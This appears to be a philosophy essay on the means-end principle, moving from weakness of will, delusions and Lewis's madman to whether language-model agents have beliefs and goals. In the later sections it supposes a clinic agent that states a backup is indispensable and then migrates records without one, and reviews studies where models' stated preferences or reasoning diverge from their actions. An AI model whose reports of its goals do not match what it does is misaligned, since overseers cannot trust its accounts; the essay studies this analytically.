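Most of these studies bear only indirectly on the means-end principle, because they measure the step from intending an action to doing it. In the miniature version of Loar's theory, that step belongs to the output law. Someone who intends to go to the gym but stays on the sofa may have willed every means she thought necessary. To test the means-end principle, a researcher would have to ask Ana three questions at the same time: whether she is set on passing, whether she thinks revising tonight is indispensable, and whether she intends to revise. The meta-analyses do not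 count the people who would answer yes, yes and no.

Research on preparation comes closer. Someone who intends to use a condom has to make sure he has one, but Sheeran and Webb report that even people who strongly intend to use one do not always take the necessary steps beforehand. Some of them may have intended to go to the chemist and never gone. Others may never have formed that intention, and if they knew they had to go, they are like Ana.

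### Is a questionnaire intention a case of willing?

Grice's principle applies to a person at a moment, and treats willing as something she either does or doesn't do. A questionnaire records how strongly she agrees with a sentence on the day she fills it in. Sheeran and Webb define an intention as an instruction a person gives herself, and add that it includes how determined she is. A person might tick "strongly agree" because she has given herself such an instruction, or because she would like to be someone who has.

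She may also change her mind before the time comes to act, and then she has not failed to do anything she still intends. Researchers can check for this by giving people the same questionnaire twice. Sheeran and Webb report that the stability of an intention over time is a better predictor of whether people will act on it than their stated certainty or the speed of their answers. Those who think the means-end principle is true by definition need evidence, besides the refusal itself, that people who refuse the means do not will the end. A second questionnaire could provide that evidence for some inclined abstainers.

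Other people may keep the aim but not the belief. Undergraduates underestimate how long their coursework will take, so a student who goes out the night before a deadline may sincerely think she has time. People torn between what they want to do and what they think they should do also find justifications for indulging themselves. If Ana tells herself on the way to the cinema that a tired student learns nothing, and believes it, she has made her attitudes coherent again by believing something her evidence doesn't support.

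Forgetting is harder to explain in either of these ways. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, which Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot to do what they had intended after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when the experimenters divided their attention. It would be strange to say that within five seconds these people had stopped willing the action or lost any relevant belief. A functionalist can say that they were still in the state of willing, but that the state failed to have its usual effect. On the view that the principle is a standard of rationality, they need not have done anything irrational. Broome's requirement, for example, concerns which intentions a person has, so someone who forgets to carry out an intention can still satisfy it.

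So each view can describe the inclined abstainers, and none implies a correlation of 0.53 rather than 0.4 or 0.7. But a correlation near zero would have suggested that no state plays the role of intending, so that the definition, like Smedslund's theorems, might have applied to nobody. It would also have prevented Davidson from saying that people are largely rational.

### Adding a plan

In an experiment that Peter Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter published in 1997, students agreed to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and finish it within 48 hours. The experimenters asked half of them to decide exactly when and where they would write it. About three quarters of these students wrote the report in time, compared with about a third of the others.

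Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention. It usually has the form "If it is seven o'clock, then I will open my notes". Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) pooled 94 tests and found that plans improved people's success in reaching goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer's *The when and how of planning* (2025) pooled 642 tests and found average effects of between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the average was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none. The same article reports that one method of correcting for this left the overall average at 0.35, while another reduced it to 0.15. Plans therefore seem to help, but probably less than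 the early trials suggested.

Random assignment makes the groups in these trials similar in how much they want to reach the goal. If more people act in the group that has a plan, then some of those who failed in the other group would presumably have acted if they'd had one. That makes it less plausible that those people only wished for the goal.

The evidence counts against a defender of the definitional view who replies that making a plan turns a wish into a will. Sheeran and colleagues found that plans help more when people are already highly motivated, and in 2008 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reported that making a plan hardly changes how strongly people say they intend the goal. Planning seems to help people notice the right moment more easily and respond to it without having to think. The fault therefore seems to lie in the link between will and action rather than in a missing will,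 as when a thermostat's strip registers the cold but a loose wire keeps the heat from coming on.

This fits the functionalist's description best. A functionalist expects an aim to be distinct from its effects, so one could strengthen the connection between them without strengthening the aim. But the other views are also compatible with it. The students without a plan had agreed to write the report, so most of them presumably intended the means as well as the end. Someone who defines willing an end as willing the means can still accept that people forget to do what they will.

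### Weakness of will

The most troublesome case for philosophers is someone who neither forgets nor changes her mind. Suppose that Ana thinks in the middle of the film that it would be better to be at home revising, knows that she could leave, and stays. Socrates thought that nobody acts in this way. Davidson thought that people do, but in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) he noticed that it seems to conflict with two principles he did not want to give up:

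- If a person wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes that she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she intentionally does either of them.
- If a person judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.

Together, these principles link judgement to want and want to action. If Ana judges that it would be better to revise than to watch the film, the principles imply that she wants to revise more and so will not intentionally stay and watch the film. But she does intentionally stay and watch it.

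Davidson's solution is to distinguish Ana's judgement from the kind the two principles are about. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. These claims do not contradict each other, because each is only about what one piece of evidence supports, not about whether it will rain. Davidson thinks that judgements about what to do can have the same form. Even when Ana judges that revising is better "all things considered", she is judging that it is better in relation to all the reasons she has thought of. The two principles are about unconditional judgements that one action is simply better than another. Ana can therefore stay at the cinema without violating either principle, as long as she has not concluded unconditionally that revising is better. Since she stays intentionally, Davidson says that her unconditional judgement is in favour of staying.

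Ana is still irrational. She violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best given all the available reasons. In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), he tried to explain how anyone could ignore this principle. Ana's desire to see the film is a reason to stay in her seat. It also causes her to set the principle aside, but it is not a reason for doing that. Davidson thinks that we have to regard her mind as partly divided to make sense of how one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it.

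Weakness of will need not involve temptation, either. Davidson describes a man who has just got comfortable in bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He concludes that, all things considered, he would do better to stay where he is, because one night will do his teeth no harm and getting up will spoil his sleep. He gets up and brushes them anyway, failing to do what he judges best because his sense of duty is too strong for him.

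Grice and Judith Baker's "Davidson on 'Weakness of the Will'" (1985) criticised Davidson's solution, questioning whether there is really a gap between judging that something is better all things considered and judging that it is better. If Ana has gone through only the reasons that occurred to her, and suspects there are others, she might sensibly put off drawing a conclusion. But if she thinks she has considered everything she needs to, it is hard to see what she still has to settle before she can judge that revising is simply better. If nothing remains, she has already reached the unconditional judgement, and she acts against it when she stays in her seat.

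This seems right about the ordinary case. A person who watches a film thinking "I should be at home" does not seem to have concluded that the cinema is the better place to be. Davidson has also moved the irrationality from between judgement and action to between two judgements. It is no easier to understand how somebody could conclude the opposite of what she thinks her reasons support than how she could act against her conclusion.

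The definitional view keeps its principle by denying that Ana willed to pass, and Davidson keeps his by denying that she judged, without qualification, that revising was better. Grice has less need to deny either, because his laws hold only other things being equal. He can allow that Ana drew the conclusion and that it failed to have its usual effect, and so can a functionalist who treats his laws as tendencies. If the principles are standards for rational agents, Ana fell short of one.

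Asking Ana would not settle who is right. Suppose an observer leans over in the dark and asks her whether it is better, full stop, for her to be here. If she says that it isn't, and still doesn't move, Davidson has to say that she is insincere, that she is only repeating what her reasons support, or that she does not know her own mind. Any of these could be true, and we might find evidence for one of them. But the rival accounts would not have predicted a different answer, so her reply is consistent with Davidson's theory, though it gives us a reason to prefer a simpler description of her.

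### Delusions

Ana's lapse lasts an evening, but some people seem to be irrational in a deeper and more lasting way. They are a harder test for what Smithies and colleagues call the Rationality Constraint, the claim that nobody can have beliefs without being at least minimally rational. Smithies and colleagues think this claim is false, but not because of anything psychologists or psychiatrists have observed.

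Smithies and colleagues begin with experiments on reasoning. In one by Peter Wason, people see four cards, marked A, B, 1 and 2, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most people realise that they should turn over the A but not that they should turn over the 2, which would break the rule if it had an A on the back. Such mistakes rule out the view that believers have to be perfectly rational, but few philosophers hold it. Smithies and colleagues point out that even psychologists who take a gloomy view of human reasoning think that people often reason well.

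The results are a little more awkward for Lewis, who defines belief by platitudes that everyone knows. People are surprised by how badly they do on the card test, which suggests that they are less rational than folk psychology implies. But Lewis requires only that our states fit the platitudes nearly enough, and they may still do that.

People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. Some become upset or aggressive towards the supposed impostor. Others live contentedly with the "impostor" and show no concern about what has happened to the missing person. Suppose a man in the second group says that he loves his wife and wants her back, and agrees that he will never see her again unless someone looks for her. Yet he doesn't call the police or intend to. His case seems like a much stranger version of Ana's.

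If the means-end principle is true by definition, he lacks either the will to get her back or the belief that she has gone. Some philosophers do deny that delusions are beliefs. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that they are imaginings the patient mistakes for beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no clear answer in such cases, because the patient's dispositions only partly match the stereotype of a believer. Smithies and colleagues reply that the patient says, with apparent sincerity and conviction, that an impostor has replaced his wife, and that we normally take this to settle what a person believes.

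Delusions can also have some of the effects we expect of beliefs. One patient had Cotard delusion, in which people say that they are dead. When he visited South Africa, he inferred from the heat that he must be in hell. The inference makes some sense given the premise that he was dead, and a functionalist can cite it as evidence that the delusion plays enough of the role of belief to count as one.

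Lisa Bortolotti argued in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2010) that delusions are beliefs, so we should be willing to give up rationality as a condition on belief. Smithies and colleagues agree that delusions are beliefs but think this conclusion does not follow. Bortolotti herself emphasises that delusions differ only in degree from ordinary superstition, prejudice and self-deception. If the standard of rationality is too high for superstitious people to meet, we do not need delusions to refute it. If it is low enough for them to meet, deluded patients probably meet it too. Davidson could add that such a delusion usually concerns one subject, while the patient still reasons about meals, trains and money much as other people do.

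This argument defends the claim that believers must usually be rational, but not the means-end principle as Grice stated it. That principle rules out even one man who wants his wife back, believes that somebody has to look for her, and does not will that anyone do so. Anyone who accepts that description of him has to weaken the principle or add an exception.

### The madman

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis imagines a madman, far stranger than any patient, who feels pain just as we do but whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. His pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. It does not make him groan, and he has no wish to get rid of it. Lewis also imagines a Martian whose pain has the same causes and effects as ours but who has no neurons. Functionalism implies that the Martian is in pain, because his state has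 the right role, but it also seems to imply that the madman is not.

To include both, Lewis proposed that a kind of state has its role in a population and need not play it in every individual. A malformed heart that has never pumped blood is still a heart, because organs like it pump blood in other people. Similarly, the madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in human beings generally.

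Lewis applied the same idea to beliefs and desires. Suppose neuroscientists have found the condition that plays the role of desiring fame in nearly everybody, and a man called Karl has it. In Karl, it only makes him polish his shoes. On Lewis's account, Karl desires fame even though he has no tendency to pursue it and nothing in his behaviour would lead anyone to say he desires it.

This gives functionalists a way to deal with people who never take the means to some end, even when nothing identifiable is interfering. The law describes what a state typically does in human beings, and Karl is not typical. But the account is more plausible for pain than for the will. We saw earlier that it was hard to accept that Ana would still will to pass if a surgeon disconnected her will from everything it normally does. On Lewis's account she would, because the same condition goes on working normally in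 everyone else. We can imagine the madman's pain by imagining how it feels, but it is much less clear what we would be imagining if we supposed that Karl is set on becoming famous.

It also makes what Karl desires depend on other people. Suppose that a virus slowly spreads his condition through the human race, until the state leads most people to do nothing but polish their shoes. If only living people count in deciding what is typical, Karl will stop desiring fame at some point in the epidemic, though nothing in him has changed. Lewis could count the dead as well, but that would only delay the change. He admitted that this dependence is counterintuitive, but he thought functionalists had to accept it to allow for madmen.

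### A community of one

Smithies and colleagues try to show that Lewis's solution fails for belief. They imagine a patient with "super-Capgras delusion", a version of a real delusion with its rational effects removed. Whenever he considers the matter, he feels utterly convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife. But he has no intelligible evidence for this, and his conviction does not affect what he infers, does or says in any way that makes sense. They think he still believes it, because he feels convinced that it is true.

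Next they suppose that all of this man's beliefs are like that one, then that every member of his species is like him, and finally that he is the only member of his species, a solitary mad Martian. Lewis cannot say that the Martian has beliefs, because the Martian's states do not have the right roles in him, there are no others of his kind in whom they do, and they are not physically like ours. Smithies and colleagues conclude that functionalism wrongly denies beliefs to a creature that we can coherently imagine having them.

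They argue that any limit on how irrational a believer can be would be arbitrary, since irrationality comes in degrees. This part of the argument is weak. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, though no single strand makes the difference. A creature could likewise stop having beliefs somewhere between an ordinary patient and the Martian, even if we could not say where. The argument depends instead on the claim that a feeling of conviction is enough for belief, whatever its causes and effects.

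Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, further supports that claim. He thinks both sides can agree that beliefs are subject to certain norms of rationality. For example, a person's beliefs should cohere with one another, and she should act in ways that would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true. A state can be subject to these norms without conforming to them. Smithies argues that we cannot explain why madmen are irrational unless we say they have beliefs that violate the norms. So he accepts that rationality requires people to combine their beliefs and aims properly, but denies that they have to do so, even usually, to have beliefs.

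A functionalist can answer that the solitary Martian is no more irrational than someone in a coma, because he lacks the states that could make him irrational. It is also unclear what makes his feeling of conviction a conviction about his wife if it never connects with her, with impostors, or with anything else he thinks. Smithies and colleagues suggest that how the conviction feels may determine this, perhaps together with causal relations to the world, but they leave a theory of content for later work.

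The solitary Martian is the first case on which the views disagree. According to Lewis, he has no beliefs. Davidson could not interpret him and Dennett could not predict him by treating him as rational, so they would not count him as a believer either. Smithies thinks the Martian may have as many beliefs as we do. No observer could find out who was right by studying him, since his behaviour gives no clue to what he feels. Smithies and colleagues reply that we can understand a hypothesis without being able to test it, as we can with rival accounts of how the universe began. That is fair, but their case then depends entirely on whether we find the Martian's beliefs conceivable, and anyone who doesn't has seen no evidence that they should.

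Even if the Martian has beliefs, he may not be a counterexample to the means-end principle. To be one, he would also have to will something. Suppose he feels a strong urge to cross a valley and feels convinced that he can cross it only by walking. But he never walks or intends to, and he has never done anything because of what he wanted and believed. He may long to cross the valley, but it seems wrong to say that he wills to. If none of his beliefs guides him, he has little that could count as willing. He could therefore have many beliefs without willing anything.

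The patient with super-Capgras delusion is more of a threat to the principle, because only one of his beliefs is mad. He makes and carries out plans on every other subject, so we can plausibly say that he wills to get his wife back. If he also believes that he has to call the police to get her back, but never wills to call them, the principle has an exception. But he can be an exception only because his beliefs and will usually interact in the ordinary way.

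## Ascribing beliefs and desires to artificial agents

We make allowances for Ana, and for patients with delusions, because most of what they do makes sense in terms of beliefs and aims. With a machine, we first have to ask whether it has beliefs or aims at all. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took up this question in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979).

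McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions. Saying that a machine believes something is legitimate if it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thinks we can legitimately say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but we gain little by saying so, because thermostats are easy to understand without ascribing beliefs to them. Such ascriptions are most useful for things whose workings we know least about.

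Ascribing beliefs and desires to a program can be useful even when we have its complete text. Suppose a shared computer won't run Ben's program. Perhaps it believes that Ben has just had his turn, or that he has used up his quota. An engineer can often test these explanations without knowing much about how the system works, and then look for the part that stores the false belief.

McCarthy thought it impossible to write a single formula that defines what any machine believes. He proposed instead to judge whole schemes for ascribing beliefs to a machine. A scheme is better if the beliefs it ascribes are mostly consistent, include the obvious consequences of other beliefs and change sensibly as new information comes in. It is also better if the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, and if the scheme ascribes no more beliefs than necessary, which is why a good scheme ascribes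 none to stones. The machine believes something if every reasonably good scheme ascribes that belief to it.

The condition about goals loosely resembles the means-end principle. McCarthy asks only that the machine's behaviour be "somewhat rational", so a single failure to take the means to a goal counts against a scheme without refuting it. If someone cut a thermostat's wires to the furnace, he would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because it is still a thermostat, though broken, and because ascribing this knowledge to it may help us repair it.

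### The agent and the backup

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to move its appointment records to a new server. The agent consists of a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues and then to follow instructions, and software that carries out the commands the model writes. The agent writes that its goal is to move the records without losing any, and that making a backup first is indispensable to this. It then moves the records without making a backup, though nothing prevented it from making one.

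If the means-end principle is true by definition, the agent lacks either the goal or the belief. This is easier to accept about the agent than about Ana, whose friends have known for years that she usually pursues what she says she wants. The agent's model learned from many messages in which people say what they are about to do, and it may produce "my goal is to move the records without losing any" simply because such messages tend to begin that way. There is also some evidence that we should be wary of what models say about their goals. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices under uncertainty and found that these estimates described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

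A functionalist would consider two possibilities. The agent may have been in states that play the roles of willing and believing, but something stopped them from having their usual effect. The agent would then be an exception, as Ana may be. Or it may never have been in such states, because whatever produced the sentence about the backup had little to do with whatever produced the command. We could look for other signs of the goal, such as whether the agent counts the records after moving them. Engineers can also inspect every number in the model while it runs, but nobody can inspect Ana's brain in such detail.

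Someone who thinks the principle is a standard for rational agents doesn't need to look inside the agent. If the agent takes the necessary steps in ninety-nine jobs out of a hundred, the clinic has good reason to go on treating it as wanting to keep the records safe, and can call this failure a lapse. If it skips the backup every other time, treating it this way would no longer help the clinic decide what to trust it with.

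With Ana, we can also appeal to what is typical of people. Lewis would say that she still wills to pass if she is in the state that plays the role of that will in most human beings. But it is unclear what population the agent belongs to. Other copies of its model contain exactly the same numbers, so if the wording of the clinic's request led this copy to skip the backup, it will probably lead many other copies to skip it too. We therefore can't use them as a normal majority to compare it with. Other companies' models may work differently inside, and human beings certainly do.

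The agent talks like a human being, but its talk is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be. People learn to talk about plans while learning to make and carry them out, so when a person talks sensibly about backups, we can expect her to be able to organise one. A model might learn to talk about plans without learning to make them or carry them out.

We also can't rely on our usual sense of what counts as an excuse. We accept that exhaustion or bad news might keep Ana from revising, but an artificial agent gets neither tired nor upset. It might skip a backup because of an irrelevant word in the request, which we wouldn't accept as an excuse from Ana. We need experiments to learn how often models fail in this way and what interferes with them.

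### Do models act on their own reasoning?

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had language models play a game with several buttons that pay out varying amounts. A player who wants the largest total has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better. In one standard method, the player scores each button by adding a bonus to its average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons pressed less often, and then presses the button with the highest score. For example, a button that has averaged 0.6 over twenty presses might get a bonus of 0.6, for a score of 1.2, while a button that has averaged 0.5 over two presses might get a bonus of 1.8, for a score of 2.3.

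The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 moves. The model identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives the 58 per cent figure as 64 per cent.

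This looks like the case of the agent and its backup. But the model calculated the scores because the researchers told it to, and it need not have believed that it had to follow the scores to get a high total. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it played almost as well as the method does. So its main weakness seems to be in trying new things rather than in using what it has found out.

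*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B, which did worse. Its reasoning was correct on only 13.7 per cent of moves, and on those moves it pressed the right button 41.6 per cent of the time. Pressing a button at random would have been right about 33 per cent of the time, so the reasoning may have had little influence on what the model did.

Some apparent failures come from how researchers measure them. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models seemed to act against their own stated decisions 26.4 and 22.0 per cent of the time. But the program that extracted the decisions often picked out an action the model had mentioned only to reject. When the researchers asked the models to label their decisions explicitly, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent.

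These models, then, nearly always do what they decide to do. The failures that psychologists measure in people mostly come between deciding and doing. An artificial agent has less opportunity to fail there, because its decision and its command may be only a few words apart. If it doesn't act on its reasoning, the fault more likely lies between the reasoning and the decision, which is the step the means-end principle is about.

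*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examined this step by asking models factual questions about the situations in which they had to make decisions. For every strong system it tested, most errors came from failing to act on facts the system had right, though a strong system might make very few errors overall. Sometimes a model did not combine the facts, sometimes an irrelevant cue misled it, and sometimes it chose the wrong next step. One model understood the situations in a text game about household tasks almost perfectly, but telling it what to aim for next raised its score by 16 points, which no amount of extra information did.

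Only some of these failures resemble Ana's. A model that doesn't combine the facts is more like the woman who has not yet connected her doctor's letter with her resolution. A model that chooses the wrong next step may not know which step is indispensable, in which case it has not broken the principle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes another kind of failure, in which a model writes a correct procedure but makes mistakes carrying it out, and recommends having an ordinary program run the procedure instead. A model that fails in this way lacks an ability, like someone who can explain how to juggle but drops the balls, and Churchland's law of action already makes an exception for people who are unable to do what they want.

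### Preferences that do not motivate

We can also ask whether models want anything. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for circular preferences like those Davidson and Carlsmith found in people. In the largest models, fewer than one per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

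They then tried to summarise each model's choices by assigning every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The larger the model, the better these numbers predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

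Another of their experiments bears more directly on means and ends. They wrote twenty scenarios, each with two starting points that could lead, with different probabilities, to either of two endings. Larger models tended to value a starting point according to how likely it was to lead to an ending they valued. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it does not seem to result from how they fitted the numbers. This suggests that the models rank some things as means to others. But ranking a means highly is not the same as willing it, since Ana might rank an evening's revision above a film every time someone asks her and still not will it.

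In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences motivate models to do anything. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that if a piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

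Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the researchers instead told the models how important it was to do well, quality improved in 25 of the 28, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Ana would not revise for a prize she thought was imaginary, however much she wanted it. But promising a harmful outcome did affect the models' work, which won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done without a promise. The models may have taken the promise seriously, or their training may make them respond badly to any mention of harm. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and it did not include the most capable models.

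The result gives a functionalist a reason not to call these preferences desires. A desire has many effects, and a state that affects only how a model answers questions about outcomes has very few of them. It resembles the state that makes Karl polish his shoes, except that we know of no population in which it has more effects. Someone who thinks in terms of deeming could say that we have reason to treat the models as having preferences when we predict their choices, but not when we predict how hard they will work.

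Even coherence may not extend from one kind of question to another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If Ben would pay £20 for an umbrella and £15 for a hat, he should be indifferent between keeping the umbrella and swapping it for the hat plus £5. The models' answers were not consistent in this way. They were judgements about other people's preferences, so they do not show that models have none of their own. They do show that a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked to choose, yet answer another kind of question about preferences inconsistently.

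### Looking for beliefs inside the model

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers proposes trying to build a "thought logging" system. It would take a description of an AI's computations, and perhaps of the AI's surroundings, and produce a running list of what the AI believes, wants and so on. Including the surroundings would allow for cases like Burge's man with arthritis. The system would be like Jackman's cerebroscope, except that it would report attitudes instead of physical states. Chalmers accepts that building it would be very difficult.

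For now, researchers use probes, which are simple programs that they train to read a particular piece of information from the numbers inside a model. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards that an inner representation should meet to some degree before we call it a belief:

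- Accuracy: it is generally true, at least on subjects the model knows about.
- Coherence: what it represents fits together.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to do.

Coherence is not enough to ascribe beliefs to a model, because many of its structures are likely to be coherent. Some accounts of belief also require no inner representation. For a functionalist, how the model uses a structure matters most, because the functional role of belief includes guiding action.

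Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for cases in which a model has information but fails to use it. They had the model gpt-oss-20b move around a grid in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 moves over 200 runs. They describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked. But they asked the question separately, so the model, like the driver who remembered the email about the bridge too late, may not have been using this information when it chose the move.

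The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs with probes and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best move according to those estimates. For example, if moving left was worth 0.8 and moving right was worth 0.5, a move to the right would leave a gap of 0.3. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

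Reasoning therefore seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs and values. But the estimated values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves correctly without reasoning and 45.2 per cent with it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors in estimating the model's values.

Before the model had reasoned, probes detected with perfect accuracy whether it was carrying the key, even in situations outside their training data. But editing the model's inner states directly gave the researchers little control over its moves. When they replaced its written reasoning with reasoning from another situation, its moves followed the new reasoning. So the inner states carried the information but did not clearly play the role of a belief, while the written reasoning played part of that role.

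A model reads what it has written as it goes on writing, so the clinic agent's sentence about the backup could be part of its belief, and not only a report of a belief held somewhere inside, as we would naturally assume. A note in a diary can similarly help someone keep an appointment. If the sentence had no influence on the agent's next command, it was not part of the belief in this way.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model as it reasoned and forced it to choose. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through, and in almost every case they could check, this happened before the model had written down a decision. Engineers could look for something similar in the clinic's agent. If it had settled on making a backup but didn't make one, the fault lies between its decision and its action. If it never settled on making one, the agent is more like Ana, provided it has the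 goal and the belief at all.

### Behaviour or inner role?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) describe interpretationism, a view close to Dennett's. On this view, whether a system has beliefs and desires depends only on how well we can predict its actions by treating it as rational.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, developed a test of this kind for beliefs. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model sixteen questions about each case. Some were about how likely something was, and others called for a decision, such as whether to bet on it. Suppose a bet gains two points if Carla is the werewolf and loses one point if she isn't. A model that only wants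 points should accept the bet if it thinks the probability p that she is the werewolf is more than a third, because the expected gain, 2p − (1 − p), is then greater than zero.

The researchers inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the actual answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. These models also often treated equivalent questions differently, for example by demanding more confidence when the researchers described a decision as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

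This is good evidence that we can predict what capable models do by ascribing beliefs to them, at least when they make one decision at a time. It is weaker evidence about desires, because the instructions often specified the models' goals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether a model acts on the belief it reports. If the reported belief includes everything the model relied on, its action should provide no further information about the truth once we know that belief. If the action does provide more, the model used information it left out of its report.

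Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in "Going Whole Hog" (2025) that we should ascribe the full range of beliefs, desires and intentions to systems like ChatGPT. They start by observing that these systems answer questions and make suggestions. Answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention. These connections closely resemble Lewis's platitudes. The clinic's agent shows a possible problem for the argument. Folk psychology also connects having a goal with taking the indispensable means to it, so if an agent often fails to take those means, the same platitudes count against saying that it has the goal.

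Other philosophers ask what produces the behaviour. In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024), Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider separately whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act as beliefs and desires require. They find that the models meet the conditions for representation in several leading theories, but that the evidence about action is inconclusive.

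An example of Block's shows the difference between these approaches most clearly. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the right one. If it passed every test of behaviour, an interpretationist would have reason to say it had beliefs. A functionalist like Loar could deny that it did, because nothing in the machine combines with anything else to produce a reply. No language model works this way, since there are far too many possible conversations to store. But the example shows why a sceptic could, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

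### Could a model merely be playing a believer?

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person usually chooses an object and then answers questions about it. A model playing this part may say that it has thought of an object, and answer sensibly, without having settled on one. If we have it reveal its object several times from the same point in the game, it may name different objects, all of which fit its earlier answers.

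The clinic's agent may similarly have played the part of an engineer who wants to keep the records safe. John Searle made a related point about computer programs in 1980, when he observed that a simulated rainstorm leaves no one wet. But a program that simulates someone adding up a bill really does add it up. A functionalist thinks that belief and will are more like addition than like rain, because anything with the right role is a belief or a will.

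So the functionalist has to ask how much of the role the simulation includes. An actor who plays Ana may declare on stage that she has to revise, but he won't go home and open a textbook. The agent's words can have effects outside the play, because they really do move the clinic's records. It would be hard to say what part of the role was missing if the agent's apparent goals guided what it did in many kinds of situations, including ones nobody had prepared it for. But if those goals disappeared whenever someone reworded a request, it would be better to say that the agent was playing a part.

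How we interpret the twenty questions example also depends on whether we take the believer to be the model, a particular run of the model with its own text, or the character the model is playing. Smolin and Wilder had models reason about the same case several times and questioned them repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so a run can settle on an opinion that other runs of the same model do not share. In twenty questions, neither the model nor the run has chosen an object at the start, but once a run has written down "a teapot", that text can guide all its later answers.

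Models learn from text in which plenty of people say they must make a backup and then don't, so the agent might have been faithfully portraying a careless engineer. We could test this by giving it a different role. Zhou and Ackerman found that work by models told they were "world-class" beat work by models told they were "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. If the clinic's agent made its backups whenever it was told it was a world-class engineer, we would know that it could have made one the first time. We would also have some reason to think that the wish to keep the records safe belonged to the role, and that the model itself had no aim for them either way.
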